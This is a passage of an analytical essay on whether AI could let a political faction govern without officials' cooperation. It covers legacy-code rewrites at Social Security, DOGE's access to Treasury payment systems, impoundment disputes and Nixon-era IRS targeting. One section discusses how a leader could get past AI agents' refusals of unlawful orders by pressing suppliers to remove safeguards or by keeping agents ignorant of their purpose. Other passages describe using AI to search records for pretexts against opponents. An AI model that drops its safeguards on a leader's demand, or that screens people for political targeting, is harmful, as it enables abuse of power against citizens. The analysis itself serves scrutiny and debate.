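The Social Security Administration's *Agency Strategic Plan for Fiscal Years 2026–2030* (2026) promises to hold employees accountable for results that align with presidential policies. That is a normal aim for an agency under an elected president, and the plan does not propose using AI for it. But a cognitive proxy could apply that standard to every employee's work every day.

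DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects the bigger change to come at the top, where a single model would receive information from the agencies and advise the president. DiNapoli presents this model as an aid to decisions, but it might also show a president which agencies were stalling.

### AI that searches records for targets or pretexts

A faction can search government records for violations by a particular opponent, or search for a type of violation and pick out the opponents among the violators. Both methods used to need investigators, who read tax returns or grant reports one at a time and might notice that all the names came from one side. An AI agent could read the same files much faster, including free text such as case notes, and draft a justification for each name.

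The method works because few people or organisations comply with every rule. Rozenshtein notes that the United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases. Once AI can detect nearly every violation, officials have to decide whether to ignore each one. Rozenshtein's example is a president who orders action against every visa overstay. That would treat violators alike, but a faction would more likely search everyone for violations and act only against its opponents. Even incorrect accusations would harm them, because they would have to pay lawyers to respond.

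US law enforcement agencies already have many AI tools. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that 62% of the AI applications the Justice Department had deployed in 2025 were for law enforcement. The Federal Bureau of Investigation listed 50 AI uses, up from 19 a year earlier, and nine of them were high-impact, including facial recognition. The department also withheld some uses from its list. These figures are not evidence of searches for political opponents, but an agency with such tools would need few extra staff to run such a search.

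### AI that rewrites old government software

Many administrative systems run on programs that few people still understand. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has more than 60 million lines of code in COBOL, a language from around 1960, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025). According to an article on Democratic Rep. Larson's website, the agency runs on 3,600 connected applications, and regional offices have built their own workarounds. About 30% of the chief information officer's staff could retire, and COBOL experts tend to be of retirement age.

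These experts can obstruct an order in a way that most officials cannot. If a minister wants the software to stop paying a certain group, they can reply that the change will take eight months, and nobody else can tell whether that is true. The State Bank officials who held the keys in 1917 had similar power until soldiers arrived. AI that can read, explain and replace the old code would end the government's dependence on these experts. Whoever directed the rewrite could also add new functions, such as a quick way to suspend payments to a whole category of people. But a rewrite in a modern language, which more programmers can read, could make the system easier to audit if outsiders get to see the code.

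Two software projects in 2026 showed how fast AI can do this kind of work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into a different programming language in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub, a platform for software developers, took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, which came to more than 800,000 lines. One engineer drove most of the project with a team's support. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

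At Bun's pace, one engineer would need a little over three years for 60 million lines, and ten engineers working in parallel would need about four months. These estimates are probably too optimistic for a benefits system, because some of its rules may exist only in the code and a mistake could stop someone's pension. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest models are substantially better at COBOL than earlier ones, but that the real test is preserving business logic, exact arithmetic and the program's behavior in daily use.

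The Social Security Administration began a five-year migration away from COBOL in 2017 but stopped in 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic, according to heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund*. In March 2025, Wired reported that DOGE planned to replace the code within months. A month later, the plan was an AI-assisted upgrade that would take three years and cost about $1 billion, according to an unnamed source in Insurance Journal (2025). Drawing on dozens of insiders, Hager (2025) found in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that DOGE had ignored urgently needed upgrades.

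The quick replacement does not seem to have happened. In early 2026, the Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* still described modernisation as the work of several years. An agency spending plan puts about $2.1 billion into information technology for 2026, including $30 million for a central data layer. It has no item named for replacing COBOL, though some of that work may come under broader headings. The agency's strategic plan of August 2026 still listed aging systems among the main causes of poor service.

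Other agencies are slow too. GAO's *Information Technology*, a review of critical old systems across the government, found that only the Defense and Energy departments had no plan to modernise theirs. But the Department of Agriculture, which had a plan, did not expect to finish until 2031. Rewriting such software has quickly become easier technically, but agencies still depend on the experts who maintain it.

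### What governments had automated by late 2026

AI assists an official when it summarises a file or drafts a letter but the official still decides. It makes the decision when a claim can go from application to result without an official's judgement. The distinction matters because an official who only receives help can still refuse to cooperate.

US government-wide figures do not separate AI uses that assist officials from those that make decisions. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, published an inventory on 14 April 2026 that listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an unofficial copy of the data, counts 445 high-impact uses, which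 must meet minimum risk-management standards.

It is uncertain how much federal agencies' use of AI has grown. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth in reported uses at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts it at 69%. Agencies report their own uses, some are unsure what to include, and the inventories leave out AI that DOGE deployed. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the rise probably came from better reporting, new uses and a jump at NASA.

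Most of the AI in the Social Security Administration's plans assists officials. Its spending plan funds a tool that summarises medical evidence for the people who decide disability claims, and its strategic plan adds automated drafts of hearing decisions. A draft still influences the person who signs it, especially if that person has a long queue of cases.

The agency, which pays benefits to about 75 million people a year, has also automated some decisions completely. GovCIO's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* reports that a system called Straight Through Processing takes Medicare claims from application through adjudication. It has processed more than 340,000 claims, and the agency is extending it to some retirement claims. GovCIO discusses the agency's generative and agentic AI separately, so this system may mostly apply fixed rules. The claims it handles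 also leave less room for judgement than disability cases do.

The Social Security Administration's leaders want to go further. Its AI chief, Brian Peltier, said in June 2026 that AI agents were ready for use in the agency's core work if accompanied by strict governance and continuous testing, according to MeriTalk. *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (Office of Rep. Larson, 2026) reports that the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress the same month that it was doing more with fewer employees. Bisignano also runs the US tax agency, which is following a similar strategy. These changes may simply be good management, but they also reduce the number of people who could refuse an order.

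Albania's government has announced a larger step, in which an AI system would itself choose the suppliers for all public contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year, to reduce corruption. The announcement alone does not show how many contracts the system has awarded. Livermore, writing in The Regulatory Review, thinks this use may be defensible because corruption is a recognised problem in Albanian procurement. But contracts can help emerging communities gain political influence, and a governing coalition that fixed the selection criteria in software could shut those communities out.

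By late 2026, software could do enough of the work on simple claims, at least at one large agency. This was still a forecast for contested claims, investigations and hearings. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter acknowledge in Lawfare that AI has yet to transform the executive branch, and they expect government to keep lagging behind private companies.

### Whether AI agents would refuse

AI agents might not obey. Developers already train models to decline some requests, and Forethought's paper does not assume that AI will be loyal to leaders by default. The paper predicts pressure for government AI to follow the law and ethical norms as well as instructions. A refusal by AI could even be more effective than a strike, because some of 1,000 caseworkers will comply with an unlawful order, while 1,000 copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way.

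That uniformity also means that a leader has to overcome the refusal only once. The leader can press the supplier to change the model, and the Lawfare article lists government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards among current threats to the rule of law. If the model is openly released, the leader can change it without the supplier's consent. A leader could also keep the agents ignorant of what they are doing. An agent that sees one claim at a time cannot know that most of the people denied are opposition voters. The Forethought paper adds that AI usually has less context than people do and is easier to fool.

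Even an honest designer will sometimes be unsure what an AI system should do. In a constitutional crisis, for example, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal. A system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without ranking them, will sometimes carry out an illegal order. One proposed remedy is law-following AI, which would refuse illegal actions no matter who ordered them.

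The argument also assumes that the people in charge configure the agents, but an agency's engineers or an outside company may do it. Schneier and Sanders warn that the few companies behind the main models could change how those models behave without anyone outside noticing. A faction that replaced its caseworkers with AI agents might therefore depend on a supplier instead.

Ordinary software that applies fixed rules already obeys whoever sets them. The premise that general-purpose AI agents will be as obedient is a forecast, and whether it holds depends on what governments buy and what the contracts allow.

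### Named officials and human approval

Even obedient AI agents would lack legal authority, which usually belongs to particular people. DiNapoli notes that a president cannot delegate some powers. The Justice Department's legal advisers have concluded, for example, that only the president may decide whether to approve a bill. If a president replaced cabinet members with AI agents, it would be unclear whether the agents counted as "Officers of the United States" under the Constitution.

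However, one person can approve many decisions. Livermore argues in The Regulatory Review that human control is only formal when it consists of many isolated workers clicking "approve". A faction that had to keep human signatures would need a few willing signatories instead of thousands of willing caseworkers. They would bear personal legal responsibility for everything the AI agents did, which might make them more cautious than an ordinary caseworker. But the faction would know exactly which posts it had to fill.

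The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong for now, because no faction could run a large US agency today without officials' cooperation. But a faction could plausibly soon need far fewer officials, and the calculation about disclosure suggests that this alone could weaken the check considerably.

### Whether automated decisions are easier to inspect

An AI agent's instructions are text that an agency can store with the file the agent read and the answer it gave, whereas a biased caseworker's motive goes unrecorded unless the caseworker writes it down. An inspector could rerun a refused claim with only the claimant's address changed and see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a human official. Rozenshtein also grants that algorithms may be more consistent and accurate than the officials they replace.

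Inspectors would need complete records to do this. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could make funding for a presidential model conditional on preserving its prompts, outputs and logs. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask in Lawfare whether developers could design government AI to send automatic updates to congressional committees. Neither idea has been adopted, and agencies have already withheld records about DOGE from GAO. An agent's instructions may also explain only part of its behaviour, since the rest comes from its training. A faction would have good reason not to keep full records, though an honest government could use them to prove that it treats people alike.

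### Elected leaders and tighter control

If officials could no longer obstruct a usurper, they also couldn't obstruct an elected government, which some people would welcome. Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could, in theory, let new leaders carry out voters' wishes faster.

Rozenshtein rejects the constitutional version of this view. The US Supreme Court has reasoned that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation, and that the president must oversee the execution of the laws. On that reasoning, an AI that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. Rozenshtein calls this conclusion absurd, and thinks that professional independence and dissent among officials may be what prevents tyranny. In The Regulatory Review, Livermore likewise holds that even elected leaders should meet resistance inside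 the government.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. Obedient AI agents might have served the Weimar Republic's elected ministers better than the officials those ministers inherited. The case for tighter control is strongest when a policy is lawful and voters can see its results. The case is weaker when the AI has to guess. If a model wrongly predicts the president's view on a permit, voters can only blame the president for a choice the president never made. And if an order would help the government win the next election unfairly, voters may not get a fair chance to punish the government for it.

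Easier control would also raise the stakes of each change of government, as Schneier and Sanders point out. A party that built such a system would have to hand it over to its opponents after losing an election. That gives the party a reason to add safeguards while in office, but a stronger reason to avoid losing.

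## Control of government payments

To stop someone's federal payment in the United States, a faction would normally need help from officials at both the agency that owes the money, which decides whether to pay, and the Treasury, which sends it. In early 2025, a small DOGE team gained access to the Treasury's part of this process, and two audits have since examined what it did there. The larger disputes of 2025 and 2026 were about agencies withholding money that Congress had told them to spend.

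### The path of a payment

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the Bureau of the Fiscal Service sent nearly 1.3 billion payments for more than 250 federal bodies. These payments totaled over $6 trillion, or more than 88% of all federal payments, according to the Treasury inspector general's audit *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls* (2026).

Suppose the Department of Agriculture owes $2,000 to a repair firm. The payment would go through these steps:

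1. A data entry operator at the department creates a payment schedule, a batch of similar payments that go out together, in the Secure Payment System (SPS).
2. The payment file arrives in the "landing zone" of the Payment Automation Manager (PAM), the bureau's main processing system. PAM checks the file and sends the department a report on payments that may be improper or fraudulent.
3. A certifying officer at the department, who must be a different person from the data entry operator and can be personally liable for mistakes, confirms in SPS that the payments are legal, proper and correct.
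4. PAM processes the certified schedule. If the firm has overdue debts to a federal or state agency, the bureau can withhold some of the money to repay them.
5. The bureau sends the payment file to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which makes the payment, usually electronically.
6. A separate accounting system records the payment.

Files wait in the landing zone before anyone has certified them, according to *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (Robinson, 2025), a court statement by the official who oversees disbursement at the bureau. While a file is there, the bureau can check the payees against lists of people who have died, owe federal debts or may not do business with the government. But if a name matches, the agency that started the payment has to decide whether it is proper, according to *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*, an analysis by the Washington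 think tank CBPP.

The table lists what a person at each stage could physically do, whether or not the law allows it.

| Stage | See | Delay or block | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry, at the agency | The agency's own payees | Enter a payment late or leave it out | Enter a different bank account and hope the certifying officer misses it |
| Certification, at the agency | The schedules awaiting approval | Refuse to certify | Only with help from whoever enters the data |
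| SPS database, with write access | Schedules from many agencies | Delete or change a schedule | Change payment data, such as amounts |
| PAM, with write access | Names, bank details and taxpayer numbers across the government | Hold a file or remove a schedule | Change the bank details in a file |
| Federal Reserve | The payment files that the Treasury sends | Hold a file | Change an instruction before the money moves |

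An agency head controls only that agency's payments, while a Treasury database administrator could interfere with payments to almost everyone the government pays. But if the administrator secretly deleted a certified payment, the agency's records would no longer match the Treasury's, and the payee would probably complain. A faction would therefore find it safer to have an agency withhold the payment before certification.

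For many grants, the government instead sets up an account, and the recipient draws money from it through a system called the Automated Standard Application for Payments. An agency could cut off a university or a city by blocking withdrawals from that recipient's account.

### The DOGE team at the Treasury

Treasury appointed two DOGE team members, Thomas Krause and Marko Elez, in January 2025. David Lebryk, the department's most senior career official, had run the payment systems and left at the end of that month (Fortune, 2025). Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* describes a top Treasury official losing his job after refusing to give DOGE access. The refusal delayed the team by days at most.

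Elez was the appointee with view-only access, which covered PAM, SPS and the accounting system. He could also read source code for three systems. *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (Revolving Door Project, 2026), an advocacy group's timeline, says he could also rewrite code on two of them. But according to *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025), a sworn statement by the bureau's deputy commissioner, he worked on copies of the code and could not publish changes to the live systems.

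Krause had no account, but he could ask the bureau's staff to open any payment system and show him specific data. This "over the shoulder" access left no logs in his name, so the bureau could not give GAO a full list of what he saw.

The bureau mistakenly gave Elez write access to SPS because someone had changed the request several times between read-only and read/write, and the last version before approval specified read/write. The bureau had no process for checking that the access it gave matched what it had approved. Both audits found that the error began on 31 January and that the bureau corrected it the next day, before Elez first used SPS on 5 February. Gioeli had told the court that Elez had write access during the supervised session on 5 February and that staff discovered the mistake a day later. GAO's dates are probably more reliable because they match the account's logs.

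On 30 January, Elez emailed a file to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration, another federal agency. The file listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid them over three days. He protected the file with a password but put the password in the same email, so GAO treated the file as unencrypted. He also lacked approval to send it. The bureau's software scanned mainly for personal data leaving the government, and staff found the email only when they examined his laptop after he resigned on 6 February.

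The team also helped enforce a presidential order that paused foreign aid. On 31 January, the bureau received instructions to look in the landing zone for files with any of four account codes, three of them for refugee programmes at the Department of Health and Human Services. Staff had to send copies of those files to the State Department, which would decide the same day whether the payments could go ahead. Staff first searched by hand, and Elez then helped automate the work.

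Notes on the Crises' *Day Fifteen of the Trump Musk Treasury Payments Crisis of 2025* (2025), a critical newsletter article, argued that this let the administration block lawful spending by calling it "improper", and questioned the State Department's right to review another department's money. On 7 February, the State Department itself released four refugee files within hours because it had no authority over them. According to Robinson, the process had stopped only one payment by 11 February, at the request of the agency that owed the money. The system was short-lived, but it took only a few days to set up and could have used any other list of account codes.

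A court barred the team from the payment systems on 8 February and allowed access again under conditions on 11 April.

### Why the two audits reached different verdicts

In April 2026, GAO reported that the bureau had fully implemented only five of 14 selected security controls. In June, the inspector general concluded that the bureau's controls were generally adequate. The auditors largely agreed about what had happened, and both described the mistaken write access, the email, and the bureau's failure to have Elez sign its security rules before he started.

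GAO and the inspector general disagreed because they measured different things. GAO examined how well the bureau had controlled one person, Elez, who had unusually broad access. He never completed the required security training, and nobody gave him an exit interview. The inspector general looked at 20 users and found that the bureau had followed its procedures for 19 of them. The inspector general's staff also checked 158 payment schedules for problems such as missing certification. They did not count Elez's write access as a finding because he never used it, whereas GAO treated it as evidence of a missing control.

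The inspector general sampled payment schedules from December 2024 and from mid-February to mid-March 2025, so the sample missed the weeks when Elez had access. But the auditors also reviewed every schedule that the bureau cancelled, rejected or otherwise failed to pay between December and mid-March, to see whether the paying agency had asked for its removal. None of their seven findings concerns a wrongful removal. This is good evidence that nobody at the Treasury was secretly blocking certified payments, but it cannot rule out pressure on agencies to hold payments back before certification.

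The *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026) argues that the second audit corroborates the first. It does corroborate the facts, but not the overall rating. The bureau seems to control ordinary users well. GAO's audit is more relevant to a takeover, because a faction's staff would probably arrive as Elez did, in a hurry and with support from the top. In August 2026, GAO still listed all six of its recommendations as open.

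### What the Impoundment Control Act forbids

Impoundment means delaying or withholding money that Congress has approved. The US Constitution gives Congress control of spending. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the 1974 act of the same name lets a president withhold money in only two ways, and both require a message to Congress.

A deferral temporarily delays spending. The president may defer spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law allows it. Disagreement with the policy is not a valid reason, and the delay must end by the close of the fiscal year. A rescission permanently cancels spending, and the president may propose one for any reason, including policy. The president can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must then release it unless Congress has passed a law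 cancelling it.

Agencies can also delay payments for ordinary reasons. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, GAO found in 2021 that President Joe Biden's pause in building a border wall was a lawful "programmatic delay" while environmental reviews continued. An agency that wants to stop a payment for political reasons can therefore claim to be reviewing it, and outsiders may need months to show otherwise.

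The act is also hard to enforce. GAO investigates possible violations but relies on agencies to cooperate voluntarily, according to Brookings. In May 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told GAO that it would help with impoundment inquiries only when this did not impede the president's agenda, as Government Executive (2025) reported. GAO had about 50 such inquiries open. The federal museum and library agency did not answer GAO, so GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) relied on court testimony and public spending data to conclude that the agency had broken the law. GAO can sue to have money released, but a spokesperson told MeriTalk that this was a "last resort".

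### How withheld money becomes political pressure

Withholding money pressures recipients if they can get it back by doing what the government wants. Congress often attaches conditions to federal money, and recipients can read them before they apply. A faction would add its own conditions later, once recipients depend on the money.

In September 2026, a federal judge stopped the Trump administration from withholding some counterterrorism money from states that did not meet its demands about how they run elections, according to 95.5 WSB's *Trump can't force election changes by blocking counterterrorism funds to states* (2026). Withholding the money for this reason is close to using payments to entrench power, because election rules affect who wins power. A state that gave in might have changed its rules before any court decided whether the demand was lawful.

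Withholding money can also give the executive leverage over legislators. Between February and June 2025, the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, committed $8 billion less to grants than a year earlier, and GAO concluded that it had intended to withhold the money illegally. Senate Democrats offered to speed up votes on the president's nominees if he released some of the research money and some foreign aid, even though Congress had already approved both. Trump called the offer "political extortion" and refused, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

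Other recipients may become cautious even if their own payments continue. A charity that sees similar groups lose their grants might stop criticising the government or drop a programme that officials dislike. These effects are hard to measure because the government never has to issue a threat.

### The funding disputes of 2025 and 2026

GAO found several illegal impoundments in 2025. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* lists decisions on electric vehicle chargers, disaster relief, medical research and libraries. GAO also cleared the administration in some cases, including one about the Department of Homeland Security. The head of GAO was due to leave in December 2025, and some experts feared a loyalist would replace him and end these inquiries. But GAO was still ruling against the president nine months later.

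The biggest test of the act so far is the "pocket rescission", in which the president proposes a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45 days are over. Trump first did this in 2025, with $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Supreme Court let him withhold $4 billion of it, partly because of his authority over foreign affairs. *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026) reports that the court also thought outside groups probably could not sue under the act. *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (Executive Watch, 2026) points out that the court never decided whether the tactic was legal. If recipients cannot sue under the act and GAO will not, there may be no one who can enforce it before the money expires.

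On 25 September 2026, Trump used the tactic on about $810 million of domestic spending, including immigrant services and diversity programmes. Only five days of the fiscal year remained, and the House of Representatives was away until after the November elections. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that GAO told Congress this was illegal. The administration argues that its message to Congress lets it withhold the money until the funding expires. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said that many senators agreed with some of the cuts but that he expected the courts to decide whether the method was lawful.

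Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reported that several states, a group of education grant recipients and a group of housing charities sued within days. They relied on the Constitution and other spending laws as well as the 1974 act, and these additional grounds may help them avoid the problem of 2025. A judge temporarily kept $56 million for housing advice from expiring. The cases were still open in early October.

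Courts have more often ruled against the administration when it cancelled or froze grants. In July 2026, a Boston judge stopped it from cancelling grants to states under a clause about changed "agency priorities" (Rowe, 2026, *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states*). The same month, another judge temporarily protected nearly $1 billion for school mental health services in 15 states (Law360, *Ed Dept. Can't Cancel K–12 Mental Health Grants Worth $1B*). In September, judges found that the administration had illegally cancelled teacher-training grants and withheld education research money (Lieberman, 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*).

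Plaintiffs who win in court, however, do not always get the money. In August 2026, an appeals court barred a mass freeze of climate and infrastructure grants but said it could not force agencies to pay them (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). Recipients may have to sue separately for breach of contract.

### The cost of screening every payment

The 2025 review of foreign aid sorted payments by account code, which needs only simple software. Judging payments one by one used to be impractical. If officials spent one minute on each of the 1.3 billion payments in fiscal 2025, they would need about 21.7 million hours, or about 10,800 work-years at 2,000 hours a year.

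AI would be far cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about $0.0004 a question. At that price, 1.3 billion answers would cost about $520,000, compared with about $390 million at the January 2025 price of 30 cents.

This comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of building the system, connecting it to government databases and checking its answers. A payment record might also be longer or shorter than a test question. Mistakes would be a larger problem, because a 1% error rate would affect 13 million payments. A payment file contains a name, an amount and bank details, but usually nothing about the payee's politics, so a faction would need to combine it with other records.

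The estimate could also be too high. Many payments go to the same people every month, and a faction would have little reason to examine each one. It would not need AI to block payments to a list of known opponents. AI would be more useful for searching grant descriptions for targets and pretexts, and it could search other government records the same way.

Central screening also has legitimate uses. At the inspector general's request, the bureau searched two months of payments for obviously invalid taxpayer numbers, such as nine identical digits, and found more than 560,000 payments with such numbers, worth about $23 billion. Nobody knows how many were improper, but PAM had no check to reject them, and the government cannot collect debts from payees it cannot identify. The bureau is now considering ways to screen these numbers. Rejecting an impossible number is easy to justify, but agencies'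 certification would offer less protection if the Treasury could also reject payments for vaguer reasons.

### Whether recipients can react in time

Withholding payments may be a poor weapon because people quickly notice when money stops, and many complain or sue. The housing case supports this objection. The president announced the cancellation on a Friday, and the charities sued the following Tuesday and got a court order on Wednesday. Some of the charities were small local groups, but they sued alongside the National Urban League, a large civil rights organisation.

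Small recipients did worse when the government slowed payments without announcing it. Head Start pays local organisations to provide preschool services for poor children. GAO found that the Department of Health and Human Services illegally slowed these payments between 20 January and 15 April 2025, according to CBS News' *Trump administration violated the law by withholding some Head Start funds*. Taxpayers for Common Sense reported that payments fell to roughly 65% of the previous year's level. A 35% shortfall over 12 weeks equals about four weeks of funding. A provider with two months of reserves could survive that, but one with two weeks might have to close or borrow. The 35% figure is an average, so some providers may have lost much more. GAO issued its decision after the slowdown had ended.

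Even a quick court victory may not help if the payment system does not work. On 14 February 2025, a judge ordered the government to resume foreign aid payments. According to a letter from Rep. Connolly's office, an official promised that the payment systems would be running by 18 February, but they were not, and a judge had to issue another order on 25 February. Although aid groups had won in court, some still had no money.

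The objection is therefore strongest for large recipients and for small ones that lose money together and can share lawyers. It is weaker if a faction singles out a few small organisations and says it is reviewing their payments. Public spending data revealed the Head Start slowdown because the slowdown affected a whole national programme, but a delay to one charity's grant would barely change the totals.

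## Tax administration: selective enforcement and disclosure of returns

A tax agency can harm a political opponent by auditing them or disclosing their tax information. US officials did both in the 1960s and 1970s, and Congress later passed laws against each. An audit is harder to contest than a stopped payment because the agency can usually give a valid reason for it.

### How tax agencies choose whom to audit

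No tax agency can check every return closely. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives more than 150 million individual returns a year and in recent years has audited well under 1% of them. Its computers compare returns with what employers and banks report, and score them by how likely an audit is to change the tax due. Staff then choose among the returns that look doubtful. Other cases come from tips or from audits of a taxpayer's business partners. There are always far more doubtful returns than auditors can examine, so the agency has to leave most of them unaudited.

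The IRS used to call its aim "balanced tax enforcement", according to *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of the Church Committee's Senate inquiry into intelligence agencies. Local offices divided their effort among categories of taxpayer in proportion to the problems each had caused in earlier years. In 1952 the agency gave most of the control over investigations to its districts because congressional investigators had found widespread political influence in the IRS. There were 58 districts by the 1970s.

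### Why a single audit cannot reveal selective enforcement

Selective enforcement means applying a valid rule to some people and not others for reasons the rule does not recognise. If a charity wrongly claims an exemption, auditing it is justified. The audit is still selective if the agency ignored the same mistake at 50 other charities and chose this one because its director criticised the president. The charity's own file would not show how the agency treated the others or why it chose this one.

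Comparing audit rates can provide evidence of selective enforcement even when every audit had a valid ground. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of charities in a typical year, and 200 charities have publicly opposed the government. About four of them should face an audit. If 12 do, the probability of at least that many by chance is less than one in 1,000. Investigators would then need to check whether the 200 charities differ from others in some way that matters for tax, such as their size or how often they file late. The comparison works poorly when a faction targets only a few taxpayers, because three extra audits among 200 charities could easily be chance.

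Whether a comparison reveals selective enforcement also depends on what it measures. In September 1972, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, proposed pulling the tax files of many Republicans along with those of Democrats, then ignoring the Republican ones, according to the journal Tax Notes. The imbalance would have shown up in the hours auditors spent on each file, but not in the number of files pulled.

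### Nixon's list of opponents

Nixon said in a taped conversation that he wanted a tax commissioner who would "go after our enemies and not go after our friends". His first commissioner, Randolph Thrower, had clashed repeatedly with the White House over requests for politically motivated audits, and Nixon ordered him removed in January 1971. The attorney general recommended Johnnie Walters as a replacement who would cooperate.

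Nixon's staff soon had complaints about Walters too. An undated White House memo, the *I.R.S. Talking Paper*, says that the administration had been unable to "stimulate audits of persons who should be audited". It says that efforts in sensitive areas met "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure", three ways officials can withhold cooperation. The memo proposed installing Nixon supporters and letting the White House lawyer John Dean deal with Walters directly rather than through the Treasury.

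On 11 September 1972, Dean gave Walters a list of about 575 people whom the White House wanted the IRS to investigate. Many supported George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who looked at it briefly and told him to do nothing, according to Time's *More Evidence*. Dean kept pressing, but both men refused. When Nixon heard about it on 15 September, he said that Walters would be out after the election and that Shultz should never again question such a request. Walters left the following April and gave the list to congressional investigators later that year. Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* reported that a joint committee of Congress, after a six-month inquiry, found no evidence that the IRS had harassed people on the list with audits. The committee also noted that Walters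 had never told the Justice Department about the White House's apparent violation of the law.

Refusing was easier because the order was blatant and the commissioner's superior backed him. Nixon could replace the commissioner but few others, because the 1952 reform had left only one political appointee in the agency, as Tax Notes points out. Donald Alexander, his third choice for commissioner, also turned out to be independent, and by then Congress was investigating.

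### The Special Service Staff

By the time the commissioners were refusing individual requests, an IRS unit called the Special Service Staff had been collecting files on political activists for years. IRS managers set it up in the summer of 1969 to satisfy their critics, and kept its work secret even from most of the agency. A Senate subcommittee had just criticised an IRS official for doing too little about activist organisations, and the White House aide Tom Huston had persuaded Nixon that the agency should examine left-wing groups with tax exemptions. The Church Committee found no evidence that the White House ordered or specifically suggested the unit.

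In a 1970 memo quoted by Time, Huston wrote that the IRS could do "by administrative action" what the government could not achieve by prosecuting some of these groups.

The unit took names from other agencies and then looked for tax problems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) supplied reports on dissidents and a list of 2,300 organisations that it classed as "Old Left", "New Left" or "Right Wing". The Justice Department sent printouts of 10,000 to 16,000 names. Some were those of prominent citizens who the department thought might help calm a riot, but the unit did not know this and opened files on them too. Its targets eventually included 8,000 individuals and 3,000 groups, among them the Ford Foundation and 50 branches of the National Urban League.

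The unit could not order audits. It referred cases to the districts, and its founders expected the districts to reject any that lacked a tax reason. But the Church Committee's staff interviewed people who had handled referrals and found that the districts rarely refused. In San Francisco, an auditor examined a civil liberties library although he thought the referral, which dwelt on its staff's past Communist ties, gave inadequate grounds. He found nothing to threaten its tax exemption. A revenue officer in Los Angeles pursued someone who had filed no returns and turned out to be owed a refund. In St. Louis, a field agent recommended three times that the IRS close a case against an anti-war group, but a reviewer sent it back for more work after a call to the unit.

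Senior officials refused and lower-level officials complied, probably because the requests they received looked different. Dean's list was plainly political, whereas a referral from headquarters on an ordinary form looked like routine work. In Germany in 1933, most officials likewise followed orders that arrived through normal channels.

The results did not suggest that activists were unusually likely to evade tax. The unit checked about 5,000 names in four years and referred only 225 cases. By June 1975 these had produced $622,000 in extra tax, $501,000 of it from four cases. Alexander abolished the unit in 1973, soon after he learned that it existed. The Church Committee concluded that the unit's targets would have carried an unfair burden even if every referral had met the normal criteria, because nobody was examining other taxpayers' records as closely.

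Kennedy's administration had used the IRS in this way before Nixon's did. In November 1961, President John F. Kennedy said at a news conference that he was sure the IRS examined whether right-wing groups were misusing tax exemptions. The next day, an IRS official asked for a list of organisations to examine, and the agency drew up 18 names, partly from articles in Time and Newsweek. It added left-wing groups later to avoid charges of bias. In 1963, a White House adviser reviewed the current list and suggested removing two names, and an IRS official then proposed dropping them. A plan to examine 10,000 exempt organisations was never carried out. The agency's lawyers also limited the damage by approving only four of the 15 revocations that the project's task force recommended.

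### The laws on confidentiality and White House requests

The Church Committee found that the FBI could get almost any tax return because the IRS did not ask what the return was for. The FBI had used some returns to try to trigger audits of people whose activities it wanted to disrupt. Congress responded in 1976 by rewriting section 6103 of the tax code. Returns and the information in them are now confidential unless the law lists an exception, and each exception sets conditions on who may request the information, how, and for what purpose. Officials who wilfully disclose tax information without authority face civil and criminal penalties.

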